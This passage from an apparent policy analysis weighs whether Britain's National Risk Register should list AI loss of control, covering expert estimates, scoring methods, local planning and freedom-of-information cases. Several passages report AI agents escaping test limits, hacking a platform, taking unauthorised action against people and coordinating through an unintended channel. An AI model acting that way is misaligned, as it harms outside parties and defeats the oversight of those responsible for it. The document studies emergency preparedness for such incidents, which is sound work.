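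Loss of control spans several of the 24 categories. The closest are probably "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems capable of deception or cyber attack, for example, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. If organisations and governments kept their existing practices, the experts' average estimate of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misalignment. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%.

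These numbers would be easy to misuse in a register. Dangerous capabilities include people misusing AI, and the categories overlap, so adding them together would not give a figure for loss of control. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss also counts as catastrophic, though the financial loss is far easier to imagine. Saeri and colleagues warn that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line they use for comparison. Their 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, crosses the British boundary at 25%, even though it measures only uncertainty about the panel's average and individual opinions vary much more widely.

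The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggests that risk estimates depend heavily on which event forecasters are asked about. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event did happen, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by that date. For an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid.

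| Event | Who gave the estimate | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | US national security practitioners | Ten years | 33% (median) |
| AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | AI experts, forecasting panel | To 2031 | Roughly 15% (derived from medians) |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | AI experts, Delphi panel | 2025–2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with precautions (means) |
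| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | AI experts, Delphi panel | 2025–2030 | About 17%, or 9% with precautions (means) |
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | AI experts, forecasting panel | To 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |

None of these figures is an estimate for Britain, and none covers loss of control alone at the level of harm a national register would describe. The second row is closest on harm, since 50 deaths is within the range the British register calls moderate. But the forecasters expected such events to come mainly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyber attacks, and many cyber attacks would be misuse.

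An event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, from any AI cause, should be more likely than catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, but its estimate in the table is lower. The Delphi panel counted intangible harms, which may explain some of the difference, and the two panels may also disagree. Another possible reason is that one study reported means and the other medians, since a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot but barely affect a median.

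### How averaging can change the score

Suppose three experts estimate the chance of a moderate loss-of-control incident in Britain within five years at 0.5%, 4% and 15%. On the British register's scale, their estimates would score 2, 3 and 4.

The obvious way to combine the experts' estimates of 0.5%, 4% and 15% is to take the arithmetic mean, 6.5%, which falls in the 5–25% band and scores 4. Officials could instead use the geometric mean, about 3.1%, or the median, 4%, both of which score 3. The score therefore depends on how officials combine the estimates, even when the experts and their evidence stay the same.

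If officials think that one of the three experts is right but have no idea which, their estimate of the chance of an incident is the arithmetic mean of the three estimates. The geometric mean makes sense if they think all three experts are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low.

The methods are also sensitive to different experts' estimates. If the most worried expert lowered their estimate from 15% to 10%, the arithmetic mean would fall to 4.8% and the score to 3. If the least worried expert lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.8% and the score to 2. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other two were.

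Officials should therefore choose the method before they see the answers, or they could end up choosing the score. They should also find out why the experts disagree. If the expert who said 15% was including incidents that stay inside one company, the three were answering different questions, and no average of their answers would mean much.

However, the example is a weak argument against scoring. The two means differ by a factor of about two, much less than the width of a band, and the score changed only because the answers fell on either side of a boundary. The same could happen with a flood or a power cut, although experts would usually start closer together because the evidence is better.

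### Alternatives to a single score

A range would at least show the disagreement, and the register's entry on a large digital outage is a precedent. In the invented example, the range would be 0.5% to 15%, which touches three of the five bands. Planners could not tell from this whether to rank loss of control above or below most other risks. They would also need to know whether the range shows the experts' different best guesses or the lowest and highest figures a panel thought defensible. Real disagreement may be easier to handle than the example suggests. The middle half of the American answers, converted to a five-year period, runs from about 8% to 50% and covers only the top two bands, though those answers concern a loosely defined event.

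Splitting the risk into several scenarios would do more, because it deals with a cause of the disagreement. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph according to how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. From this they derived three degrees:

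- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and it falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A British register could leave out the first, since it would not be a national emergency, and write one or two scenarios for the second. Experts would then estimate something specific, such as an incident that interrupts essential services for a week. Stix and colleagues give no likelihoods, so officials would have to collect their own. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scheme has no obvious place for a permanent loss of control that people survive.

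Separate scenarios would not solve the problem of rapid change, but officials could address it by scoring the risk over two years, as they already do for malicious risks. They could also give one estimate for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Its experts' estimates for the largest catastrophe by 2030 differed about twelvefold between the two, so a single figure would have hidden the effect of the assumed pace of progress, which matters more than most expert disagreements. Waiting for clearer signs of danger before scoring the risk seems unwise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 39% of their respondents were confident, and 39% sceptical, that reliable warning signs would come before AI that matches humans in every field.

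A confidence rating could go alongside any of these, so that readers know whether a score rests on good data or on a handful of opinions. This would address the complaint about false authority. On present evidence, a loss-of-control score would deserve a low rating. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that the AI Security Institute's role includes making the evaluation of AI risk "more scientifically rigorous and reliable". If that work succeeds, the rating should rise in later editions even if the score doesn't change. But the rating can get lost when someone copies the score onto a matrix or into a news story, and some readers might take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

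The last option, an entry with no likelihood score, also has a precedent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience pointed out in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that the public edition gave no scores for an attack on a NATO member or for a conventional or nuclear attack on Britain. Officials may have withheld those scores because they were sensitive, so the precedent shows only that a risk can be listed without a score. An entry on loss of control would have to explain that the score was missing because the likelihood was uncertain, or readers might suspect the government of hiding an alarming figure.

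An unscored entry would best suit a permanent loss of control, because estimates for extreme outcomes are the least reliable and depend most on assumptions about future progress. But leaving a bounded incident unscored would discard some useful information. The available estimates are poor, but few suggest that the chance of serious harm from AI in the next five years is negligible.

A score also would not settle how much the government should do. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Until ministers define them, a department told that loss of control scores 3 will not know whether that is tolerable.

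Officials could also assess vulnerability, which requires much less guesswork about future AI. CLTR recommended in 2023 that they do this for every acute risk, alongside likelihood. It suggested looking at how well existing precautions work, what plans and capacity exist for a response, and how fast the danger would develop. For loss of control, officials could start with the three factors that Bengio and colleagues identify in an AI system's surroundings: how critical the systems it works with are, what it can reach, and what it is permitted to do. A department could find out this year which hospitals, banks and power companies let AI agents act without human approval, and whether their staff could cut off an agent and keep the service running.

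## How a published scenario could improve preparation and scrutiny

Officials could ask hospitals and power companies about their AI agents without publishing anything. The case for a public entry is that it would also reach people whom no official had thought to contact, some of whom might prepare better or notice a mistake. A minister made a similar case in the UK government's *Foreword* to the 2023 register, writing that Britain needed to be "more open than ever about the risks we face".

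### From a national entry to a local plan

In London, a national risk passes through two more registers before it reaches a borough's emergency plans. According to the *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*, the London Resilience Partnership works out what nationally recognised risks would mean for the capital, and Hillingdon Resilience Forum then works out what London's risks would mean for Hillingdon. The borough contains Heathrow Airport, so its planners might want to know what would happen if an AI failure stranded thousands of passengers.

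Because each register starts from the one above it, a risk missing from the national list could easily be missing from all three. Local planners could add loss of control themselves, but they would have to write the scenario from scratch, and probably few councils employ anyone who could. They would also have no national score for it to compare with their other risks. A witness told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in 2026 that it was important to understand where each risk falls on the matrix, so that all the key organisations can be involved from the start.

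News of the register spreads quickly and with little effort. Three days after the 2026 edition came out, Gwent Prepared, a local preparedness body in south-east Wales, announced it to its readers in *UK 2026 National Risk Register Published* (2026). In August, the BCI, a professional body for people who keep organisations running through disruptions, summarised the new risks in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Defence Online (2026) told suppliers that the new edition had direct implications for what the defence and infrastructure sectors would buy. The government did not have to decide in advance that any of these readers should have the information. But passing on a register is much easier than acting on it, and none of these notices shows that anybody changed a plan.

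A confidential briefing can give more detail to the few people who need it, but it works badly for anything an organisation has to discuss with its suppliers, insurers and night staff. A manager who had read a secret scenario could not quote it in a contract, or use it to persuade colleagues who lack clearance that the company should pay for a manual backup.

The UK government's 2026 guide shows how a scenario can give companies that run infrastructure specific tasks. To prepare for a national power outage, the government suggests that they check the backup generators at critical sites and look for suppliers whose delivery systems need constant power. To prepare for hostile attacks, it suggests that they consider whether their emergency plans would still work if power and water failed together. For AI loss of control, it could suggest that they find out how many of their suppliers depend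 on the same AI model.

Companies can already get advice on preventing such incidents. In August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on deploying AI agents securely, according to Narayan. A published scenario would add an official view of how long an outage companies should plan for. A company that expects to lose its scheduling system for six hours can ask staff to work late, but one that expects to lose it for two weeks needs people who can schedule by hand.

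Regulators could use the same scenario to compare companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats, including those that AI makes possible. Narayan said in September that ministers would consider clearer or stronger protections for autonomous AI, for example through a statutory code of practice. A regulator could then ask every water company how it would cope with the same five-day failure. It could also do this with a confidential scenario, but it would have to send the scenario to every company, and the scenario would not stay confidential for long.

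Insurers would probably worry most about many customers claiming at once. A scenario in which one popular AI agent malfunctions in thousands of firms would help them estimate the total cost of those claims. The likelihood score would be less useful because its bands are too wide for setting a premium.

A public entry may not tell these readers who is in charge. In 2023, CLTR asked the government to name the department or team responsible for each risk in the register, list further precautions with deadlines, and clarify how officials checked that anyone acted on the lessons of exercises. The 2020 edition had included short sections on what the government was doing about each risk, but the 2023 edition left out most of this. A hospital could learn about the risk from a loss-of-control entry but might still not know whom to call if the entry didn't name the responsible department or team.

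A published scenario is more useful for exercises that the government does not run than for those it does. For example, a hospital and its software supplier could use one to practise for the loss of an AI booking system. The government can use unpublished scenarios in its own exercises, and surprise may make a rehearsal more realistic. Officials are keeping the precise scenario for the 2027 home defence exercise secret.

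### Who could act during an incident

Most readers of the register could do little to stop an AI system that had escaped control. In 2026, agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI itself contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In another case, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but presumably only OpenAI could switch off the agents.

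Those best placed to stop an agent are the developer or operator running it, the company that owns the computers it runs on, and any organisation that has given it network access. Everyone else can only limit the damage. A hospital can disconnect an agent from patient records and go back to paper. If an agent causes a water shortage, a Local Resilience Forum can arrange bottled water and visits to vulnerable residents, much as it would after a burst pipe.

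One fair objection to a separate entry for AI loss of control is that the government already prepares for consequences that many risks share. If a town loses its water, the local forum's job is almost the same whether the cause was a software fault, a hacker or an AI agent. For local forums, the objection is mostly right, and better plans for long outages would probably help them more than a description of AI.

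The objection is weaker for the companies that have to restore the service. Engineers can usually restart and reconnect a system after an ordinary fault, but after a loss-of-control incident they might first need to confirm that the agent was no longer in it, possibly without the AI tools they normally rely on. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. A plan that relies on borrowing staff and equipment from a neighbouring county will fail if that county has the same problem.

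Defence Online reports that the government is consulting on giving regional mayors a broader formal role in emergency planning alongside Local Resilience Forums, and that this could change the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. A mayor preparing for that role could read a public entry on AI loss of control straight away.

### What Parliament and outside experts can challenge

Officials already choose outside experts to review the scores. Publication lets anyone review them, including people officials would not have thought of or would have preferred to avoid.

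In June 2026, the MP Adrian Ramsay told the Commons that the government had released a national security assessment of biodiversity loss only after the campaign group Green Alliance made a freedom of information request, and then only in redacted form, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Ramsay asked what the government was doing about the findings and when MPs could see the rest. Because of the redactions, he could press for action on the dangers he had read about but could not question the parts that officials had removed.

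The government kept more of its risk assessment secret when the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021. The committee warned that Britain was insufficiently prepared for a major threat, as Behr reported in *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?*. Computer Weekly, covering the same report, said the classified National Security Risk Assessment contained about 130 risks. The 2020 public register contained only 38. The two lists may have counted risks differently, but the public probably had no access to well over half of the risks the government was assessing.

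The 2023 edition was much more open, listing 89 risks, many of which had previously appeared only in the classified assessment. CLTR used the new detail to challenge the pandemic scenario, which assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital treatment and 2.5% would die. CLTR traced both figures to a 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza and pointed out that the government's scientific advisers had written in 2018 that a death rate above 2.5% could not be ruled out.

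That assumption makes a large difference to the death toll. If half the population fell ill, a 2.5% death rate would kill about one person in 80, and a 5% rate would kill about one in 40. CLTR needed to see the underlying assumptions to make this criticism, and a title and a place on the matrix would not have shown them. It is less clear whether officials changed the figures as a result.

Outsiders could check a loss-of-control scenario in the same way. Suppose officials assumed that somebody would contain the agents within an hour. AISI contained agents that quickly, but the hour began when it discovered the problem. In another incident that summer, hundreds of agents coordinated through an unintended channel over several days, according to Narayan. A scenario that left out the time before discovery could make the emergency look far too short. A specialist in monitoring AI agents might spot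 this omission immediately, but only if the government had published the assumption or invited them to review it.

### The pandemic entry that did not prepare Britain

Britain's record on pandemics is the best reason to doubt that publication does much good. Pandemic influenza was on the public register for years before Covid-19, and the government treated a pandemic as one of the highest-priority risks to national security, but the country was still poorly prepared. In a Commons debate in June 2026, the MP Jim Shannon recalled that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had identified "fatal strategic flaws" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

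The problem was partly the choice of scenario. Planners had concentrated on influenza and expected other new diseases to do far less harm. When the Lords debated *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in January 2023, one peer recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, Britain had recorded about 211,000, according to Parallel Parliament (2023). The peer also recalled the head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit saying that other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a gold standard.

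CLTR found the low estimate in the 2017 edition of the public register, which put the toll of a new infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100 deaths. The estimate was public for more than two years before Covid-19 arrived, so anyone could have objected to it. If experts did object, they did not change British planning in time.

The entry may still have been useful. Nobody knows how Britain would have coped if the government had kept its pandemic scenario secret, and it might have done even worse. But publication did not ensure that anyone corrected the scenario or prepared properly for a different disease. A high ranking may even have reassured some readers, if they assumed that a top risk must already be under control.

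A loss-of-control entry could fail in the same way. After the summer of 2026, the obvious scenario is an agent that escapes from a test environment and attacks other organisations. A bank that prepared only for this might strengthen its defences against intruders but overlook the agents it had installed. It might also not notice that it was losing the staff who could work without those agents. Officials could reduce this danger by publishing at least two contrasting scenarios, including one that begins inside an organisation that depends on AI.

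Governments would also need to review the scenarios often. The 100-death estimate stayed in print until a real epidemic disproved it, and AI is changing much faster than the viruses planners worry about.

### Plans for incidents involving AI agents

Researchers had identified serious weaknesses in emergency planning for AI well before the incidents of 2026. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, found problems at each stage of a response:

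- **Detection:** Governments and developers had no agreed way to recognise the warning signs. They relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and open-source models were harder still to watch.
- **Escalation:** Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment:** Ordinary security measures such as firewalls were essential but might not be enough, especially if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

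The researchers recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, consider making developers report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They wanted developers to write procedures for escalating an incident, rehearse them regularly, and have containment measures ready for quick use.

A register entry would help most with creating a shared definition, since officials cannot write a scenario without deciding what it covers. It would help less with escalation, because a reasonable worst-case scenario describes an emergency at its height, while officials on duty have to decide how to respond to the first signs. They need a trigger, such as a developer reporting that it can't stop its own agents. An entry would do almost nothing for containment, which depends on technical research and developers' preparations.

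The British government has since begun its response. On 30 June 2026, Dan Jarvis, then the defence secretary, told Parliament in *Defence Investment Plan* that £115 million would go to defences against AI threats. Narayan said in September that this would pay for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how much each would receive.

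The timing of that announcement weakens the case for a public entry. Ministers committed the money two weeks before the 2026 register came out, so they evidently did not need one to justify it. They may have relied on private assessments, including the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI Risk Register.

The Cabinet Office announced more detailed plans on 12 October. It said the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses. It might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. Officials planned to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies that would have to carry out the measures.

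The largest new sums went mainly to other kinds of protection. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the government announced £120 million more for AISI to test AI systems and develop technical standards, £60 million for a national cyber defence programme, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. This work could prevent some incidents and help officials understand others, but none of this funding is specifically for managing an emergency.

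A published entry might have led the government to plan its response sooner, though it would not have prevented the summer's incidents, since the organisations involved already had access to the security advice they needed. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan named no mechanism when answering a question in March 2026 about how preparations would be coordinated across government. If the risk had been on the public register, hospitals and local forums would have had reason to ask the same question, and ministers might have found it harder to leave unanswered.

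An entry would probably be more useful now, while the plans are still unfinished. The companies that officials want to consult need to plan for the same kind of emergency. Otherwise, a bank may design its procedures for a brief fault while its AI supplier prepares for a week-long shutdown. A scenario would also help engineers recognise near misses, because they have to know what an incident could have become.

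### The gaps in Britain's safety rules

Parliament's most detailed criticism of the government's approach concerns the rules for AI developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in October that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". The quotation comes from the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

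The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to give it access to a model before release or tell it about incidents, and they can go ahead even if the government disagrees with them about a model's safety. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified, with an estimate of how much a register entry would help with each.

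| Gap | Would a register entry help? |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Partly, by giving ministers a specific case to judge |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | No |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use before release | No |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | No |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Slightly, by showing which near misses matter |
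| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Slightly, since an exercise could show when ministers would need it |
| Weak safeguards for releases that developers cannot reverse | No |
| Inadequate liability and compensation | Possibly, since companies might find it harder to call the harm unforeseeable |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

Closing most of these gaps requires new laws or stronger institutions. For example, a developer cannot recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded, and a scenario written for hospital managers would not change that. The committee recommended a combination of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

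An entry could still strengthen the argument for some of these laws. If the government published a scenario in which AI agents disrupted hospitals for a week, MPs could ask which minister had the power to order the developer to shut them down.

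## Whether publication makes officials less frank

All of these benefits depend on officials writing down what they really think. People in government often object that officials will stop doing so if they expect outsiders to read what they write. Lawyers call this the "chilling effect".

Officials could hold back by lowering a score, leaving out a risk that would embarrass a minister, or writing a vague entry and explaining the real worry only in a meeting. The last may do the most damage, because a colleague who takes over the job a year later would find no record of the worry. In an entry on loss of control, an official might lower the likelihood score from 4 to 3, or delete an admission that nobody had planned for the scenario.

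The objection applies mainly to internal registers, which staff write for managers and ministers and update often. It applies only indirectly to the National Risk Register, which officials write for outside readers. They might still soften a score in the classified assessment if they knew the score would later become public. The AI Risk Register is an internal document that ministers once promised to publish, so the objection applies to it directly.

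Two long disputes under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 tested the argument. The Act lets anyone ask for information that public bodies hold, subject to exemptions. Most of the exemptions relevant here are "qualified", meaning officials must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Anyone refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

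### The health service register

In November 2010 the MP John Healey asked the Department of Health for its "transition risk register", a list of what could go wrong in the government's planned reorganisation of the National Health Service (NHS). The department refused because it was still developing the policy. It also refused a journalist's later request for its strategic risk register. The Information Commissioner ordered the department to release both registers, and it appealed, according to the Commissioner's report to Parliament, *Ministerial veto on disclosure of the Department of Health's Transition Risk Register* (2012).

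The government's witnesses were Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, and Una O'Brien, the department's most senior official. O'Brien told the tribunal that publication would lead to a "wildly speculative" assessment of the risks and seriously damage the advice ministers received (Dyer, 2012, *Government adviser argues for risk register of NHS changes to be kept private*).

In March 2012 the tribunal ordered the release of the transition register but let the department withhold the strategic one. It found no actual evidence of a chilling effect. It noted that the government had already released reviews of the identity card scheme and a risk register for Heathrow's expansion, with no sign of the harm the department predicted. The tribunal did accept that officials needed a "safe space", time to work on an unsettled policy without a public row. That need fades once ministers have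 decided, whereas a chilling effect would continue into later documents.

Ministers vetoed the order in May 2012, after the reorganisation had become law. In his statement of reasons, which the ICO reprinted, the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, predicted that officials would play down controversial issues, add arguments for taking risks and water down the red, amber and green ratings. He relied heavily on the judgement of O'Donnell and O'Brien. The Commissioner replied that Lansley had not shown why the case was exceptional, as the government's policy on vetoes required. The veto kept the register secret, but it is not evidence of whose prediction was right.

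In the Commons debate two days later, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 10th May 2012* (2012), Andy Burnham, then the opposition's health spokesman and now Prime Minister, called the veto a cover-up. Lansley replied by quoting Burnham, who as a minister in 2007 had said that publishing a departmental register would probably "reduce the detail and utility of its contents". The Labour government in Wales had refused a similar request a month before the debate for much the same reason. Both main parties seem to find this argument more convincing in office, either because they learn something there or because they have more to lose from disclosure.

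### The Universal Credit registers

In spring 2012, the Department for Work and Pensions was preparing to introduce Universal Credit, a single payment that replaces several British welfare benefits. Tony Collins, who writes about government computer projects, asked for internal reviews of the programme's progress. John Slater, an IT specialist, asked for its schedule of milestones, its risk register and a list of problems that had already occurred. The department refused, arguing that release would inhibit frank advice and harm the conduct of public affairs.

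Sarah Cox, a witness against disclosure, feared that staff would write bland entries with the press in mind. When the other side asked for firm evidence, she cited her experience of how people react. The First-tier Tribunal (2014) was not persuaded and ordered the release of all the disputed documents. It reasoned that departments had been answering freedom of information requests for almost ten years and could easily have compared documents written before and after a disclosure.

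A higher court, the Upper Tribunal, overturned that decision in *Department for Work and Pensions v Information Commissioner & Ors* (2015). Judge Edward Jacobs called the comparison an "unrealistic and unattainable standard". He reasoned that officials who had become more guarded would be unlikely to admit it or leave written evidence of it. He also warned that a journalist with an agenda could easily find damaging passages in the 100-page register. His point about proof also applies to the health service case. A lack of evidence for a chilling effect is only weak evidence against one, because the people affected would have good reason to hide it.

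A different panel reheard the case in 2016, and the department's evidence proved weak. Cox had predicted that authors would add explanations and caveats, making the documents longer. The new witness, Cath Hamp, expected shorter entries, with the sensitive parts explained aloud. She accepted that both predictions were educated guesses. Hamp also knew of no change in officials' behaviour after three earlier disclosures, about identity cards, a badger cull and the HS2 railway. But she knew little about those cases, so behaviour may have changed without her knowing.

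Hamp's most concrete evidence was about leaks. After a newspaper obtained an early review of the programme, staff felt "under siege" and managers brought in security measures that made the work less efficient. The leak of a report on morale in 2013 made colleagues trust one another less. These were reported changes in behaviour rather than predictions, although Hamp joined after the first leak and learned about its effects from others. Leaks are also a poor guide to the effects of official disclosure, because they come without warning and leave colleagues wondering who was responsible, whereas a department can prepare for a formal release and explain the document.

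The First-tier Tribunal (2016) again ordered disclosure. The panel said that even if it accepted the department's evidence in full, officials would still identify the risks and would only describe some of them differently. It expected competent managers to notice if junior staff became too cautious. Officials also had a selfish reason to be clear, since a later inquiry might blame them for playing down a problem.

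The panel drew on a 2015 ruling in another case, in which Mr Justice Charles pointed out that officials already know a tribunal may order the release of anything covered only by a qualified exemption. They therefore can't claim to have written frankly because they were sure of secrecy.

The programme's history also suggests that secrecy does not guarantee frankness. In November 2011 the work and pensions secretary said that Universal Credit was "on track and on time". In 2013 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that reviewers had found a "good news" culture in the programme team. The registers had been private while this culture developed. By late 2015 the programme was about three years behind schedule.

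The department gave Slater the risk register in 2016, four years after he asked for it, but ministers did not change their general position. In Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2016), Priti Patel said that publishing risk registers would make it harder to assess risks fully and frankly. Two years later the government released old project reviews, but the minister responsible said it would not publish future ones, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP to publish key documents on Universal Credit*.

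Collins later wrote on his website, Campaign4Change, that commentators were surprised by how mundane the documents released in 2016 were. The department may have exaggerated the danger of releasing them, or their authors may have written cautiously from the start.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect

The health service tribunal cited one piece of research, by the Constitution Unit at University College London, which found little evidence that freedom of information had a chilling effect. The research is relevant, but Judge Jacobs's problem applies to it, since officials may not admit that they have become less frank. Neither dispute produced a study comparing risk registers before and after a disclosure.

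Researchers could do such a study by comparing registers from a department that had to release one with registers from similar departments that did not. They could rate how specific and critical the entries were without knowing which was which. Access would be difficult because they would need registers written after the release, which the government does not normally publish. In Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2017), the minister Damian Hinds said that releasing documents of this kind was not government policy. Ministers could let the National Audit Office do the comparison in confidence.

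The AI Risk Register could also be used to test this. A chilling effect would start when officials expect publication, so it could have begun with the ministers' promise of February 2024. Officials could check whether entries became vaguer or scores fell after that date without new evidence to justify the change. The result would need careful interpretation, because AI was changing quickly and the promise had faded by the end of the year. But if the entries stayed just as blunt, it would be harder to argue that publication would make them less frank.

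### Which exemptions could cover the AI Risk Register

No tribunal appears to have ruled on the AI Risk Register. If someone requested it, the government could rely on several exemptions, and might need different ones for different passages.

| Section of the Act | What it protects | Public interest test? | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Information due for later publication | Yes | The whole register, if ministers still intend to publish it |
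| 23 | Information from or about the security services | No | Passages supplied by MI5 |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Weaknesses in the defences of essential services |
| 26 | Defence | Yes | Risks to military systems |
| 35 | Development of government policy | Yes | Options for AI laws still under discussion |
| 36 | Frank advice and the conduct of public affairs | Yes | Blunt criticism of existing plans |
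| 43 | Commercial interests | Yes | Companies' confidential test results |

Officials have already cited sections 22, 26 and 43 together in declining to name the AI program helping with a defence review, according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*.

To use section 22, ministers would have to say that they still intended to publish the register, which they have avoided saying since 2024. Section 35 looks stronger, because the government is still deciding how to regulate AI and respond to incidents involving AI agents. It would weaken as ministers settled those policies.

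The chilling effect argument concerns how officials will write in future, so it could justify withholding almost any candid document. A national security argument instead depends on what a hostile reader could learn from a particular passage, and the danger may last for years after the policy is settled. Judges are also more willing to trust the government on national security. In 2014, the First-tier Tribunal said it had less need to defer to senior officials on managing a benefits programme than on security or foreign policy.

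A national security claim depends on particular passages, so it can also leave more of the document open. DSIT, the department that created the AI Risk Register, released a report connected with the 2024 general election after removing parts of it on national security grounds. The ICO (2025) rejected a complaint about the redactions. Officials could likewise remove the description of a weakness in hospital networks from a loss-of-control scenario but publish how long hospitals might have to work without their computers. National security would be a poor reason to withhold the register's entries on ordinary economic risks.

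A court might also treat the existence of a scenario differently from its contents. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a 2026 case about Home Office reports, the Home Office had already released 26 report titles, so the Commissioner accepted that those titles were not exempt. He still maintained that the reports themselves were exempt. Ministers have already confirmed that the AI Risk Register's loss-of-control scenarios exist, but they could still argue for withholding the contents.

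### Whether a separate public version would be blander

Officials could avoid much of the problem by leaving the internal register as it is and writing a separate version for the public. The Department of Health did this on the day of the veto. It explained in *Transition Risk Register will not be published* that the new document gave the main information about the risks but protected the original's "language and form".

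The result was much blander. The Department of Health's *Transition Programme Risks* (2012) grouped the dangers into nine areas and phrased each as an aim, such as "How to minimise disruption for staff and maintain morale during transition". It described what the department had done about each area but left out the wording of the individual risks. An early draft of the real register had listed 43 areas of risk with scores, according to the BBC's *Leaked document warns of NHS risk*. Officials had scored a loss of financial control four out of five for both likelihood and impact. In the public version, the closest heading began "How best to ensure financial control", and readers could not tell that officials had considered serious trouble likely.

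The draft was about two months older than the register Healey requested, so some scores may have changed. The comparison also gives no evidence about whether officials would have softened the internal register. It does show how much a department can leave out when it writes its own summary with no rules about what to include.

The National Risk Register shows that a separate public version can keep more of the substance, including most of the scores. The standard format makes it harder for officials to replace a score with a reassuring aim. The subject also matters, because the NHS register described the dangers of ministers' own policy while Parliament was fighting over it, whereas few people would blame a minister for floods.

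Loss of control is somewhere in between. AI developers would probably be the most direct cause, but officials writing a frank entry might have to admit that no minister could order a developer to shut down its agents, and might have to criticise companies whose investment the government wants. They would be most tempted to make those passages vague. They would have less reason to soften the estimate a hospital most needs, which is how many days it might lose its booking system.

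The independent experts who review scores for the NSRA could check that the scores in the public summary matched those in the internal version. They would notice if officials had softened the summary, but would find it much harder to tell whether officials had softened the internal version.

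## What openness does to public trust

A frank entry on loss of control could still reduce people's trust in the government. People debating openness often conflate three claims: that people trust a source more when it is open with them, that openness wins support for a policy, and that trust collapses when people discover a secret. The evidence for each is different, and openness about a danger can raise trust in officials while lowering support for their plans.

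### Openness about how government works

People who think their government is open usually say they trust it more, as Ripamonti noted in a thesis reviewing the research. But many of these studies ask the same people about both openness and trust, and someone who likes the government may rate it highly on everything. Experiments that randomly assign which information people see avoid this problem, but their results are more ambiguous.

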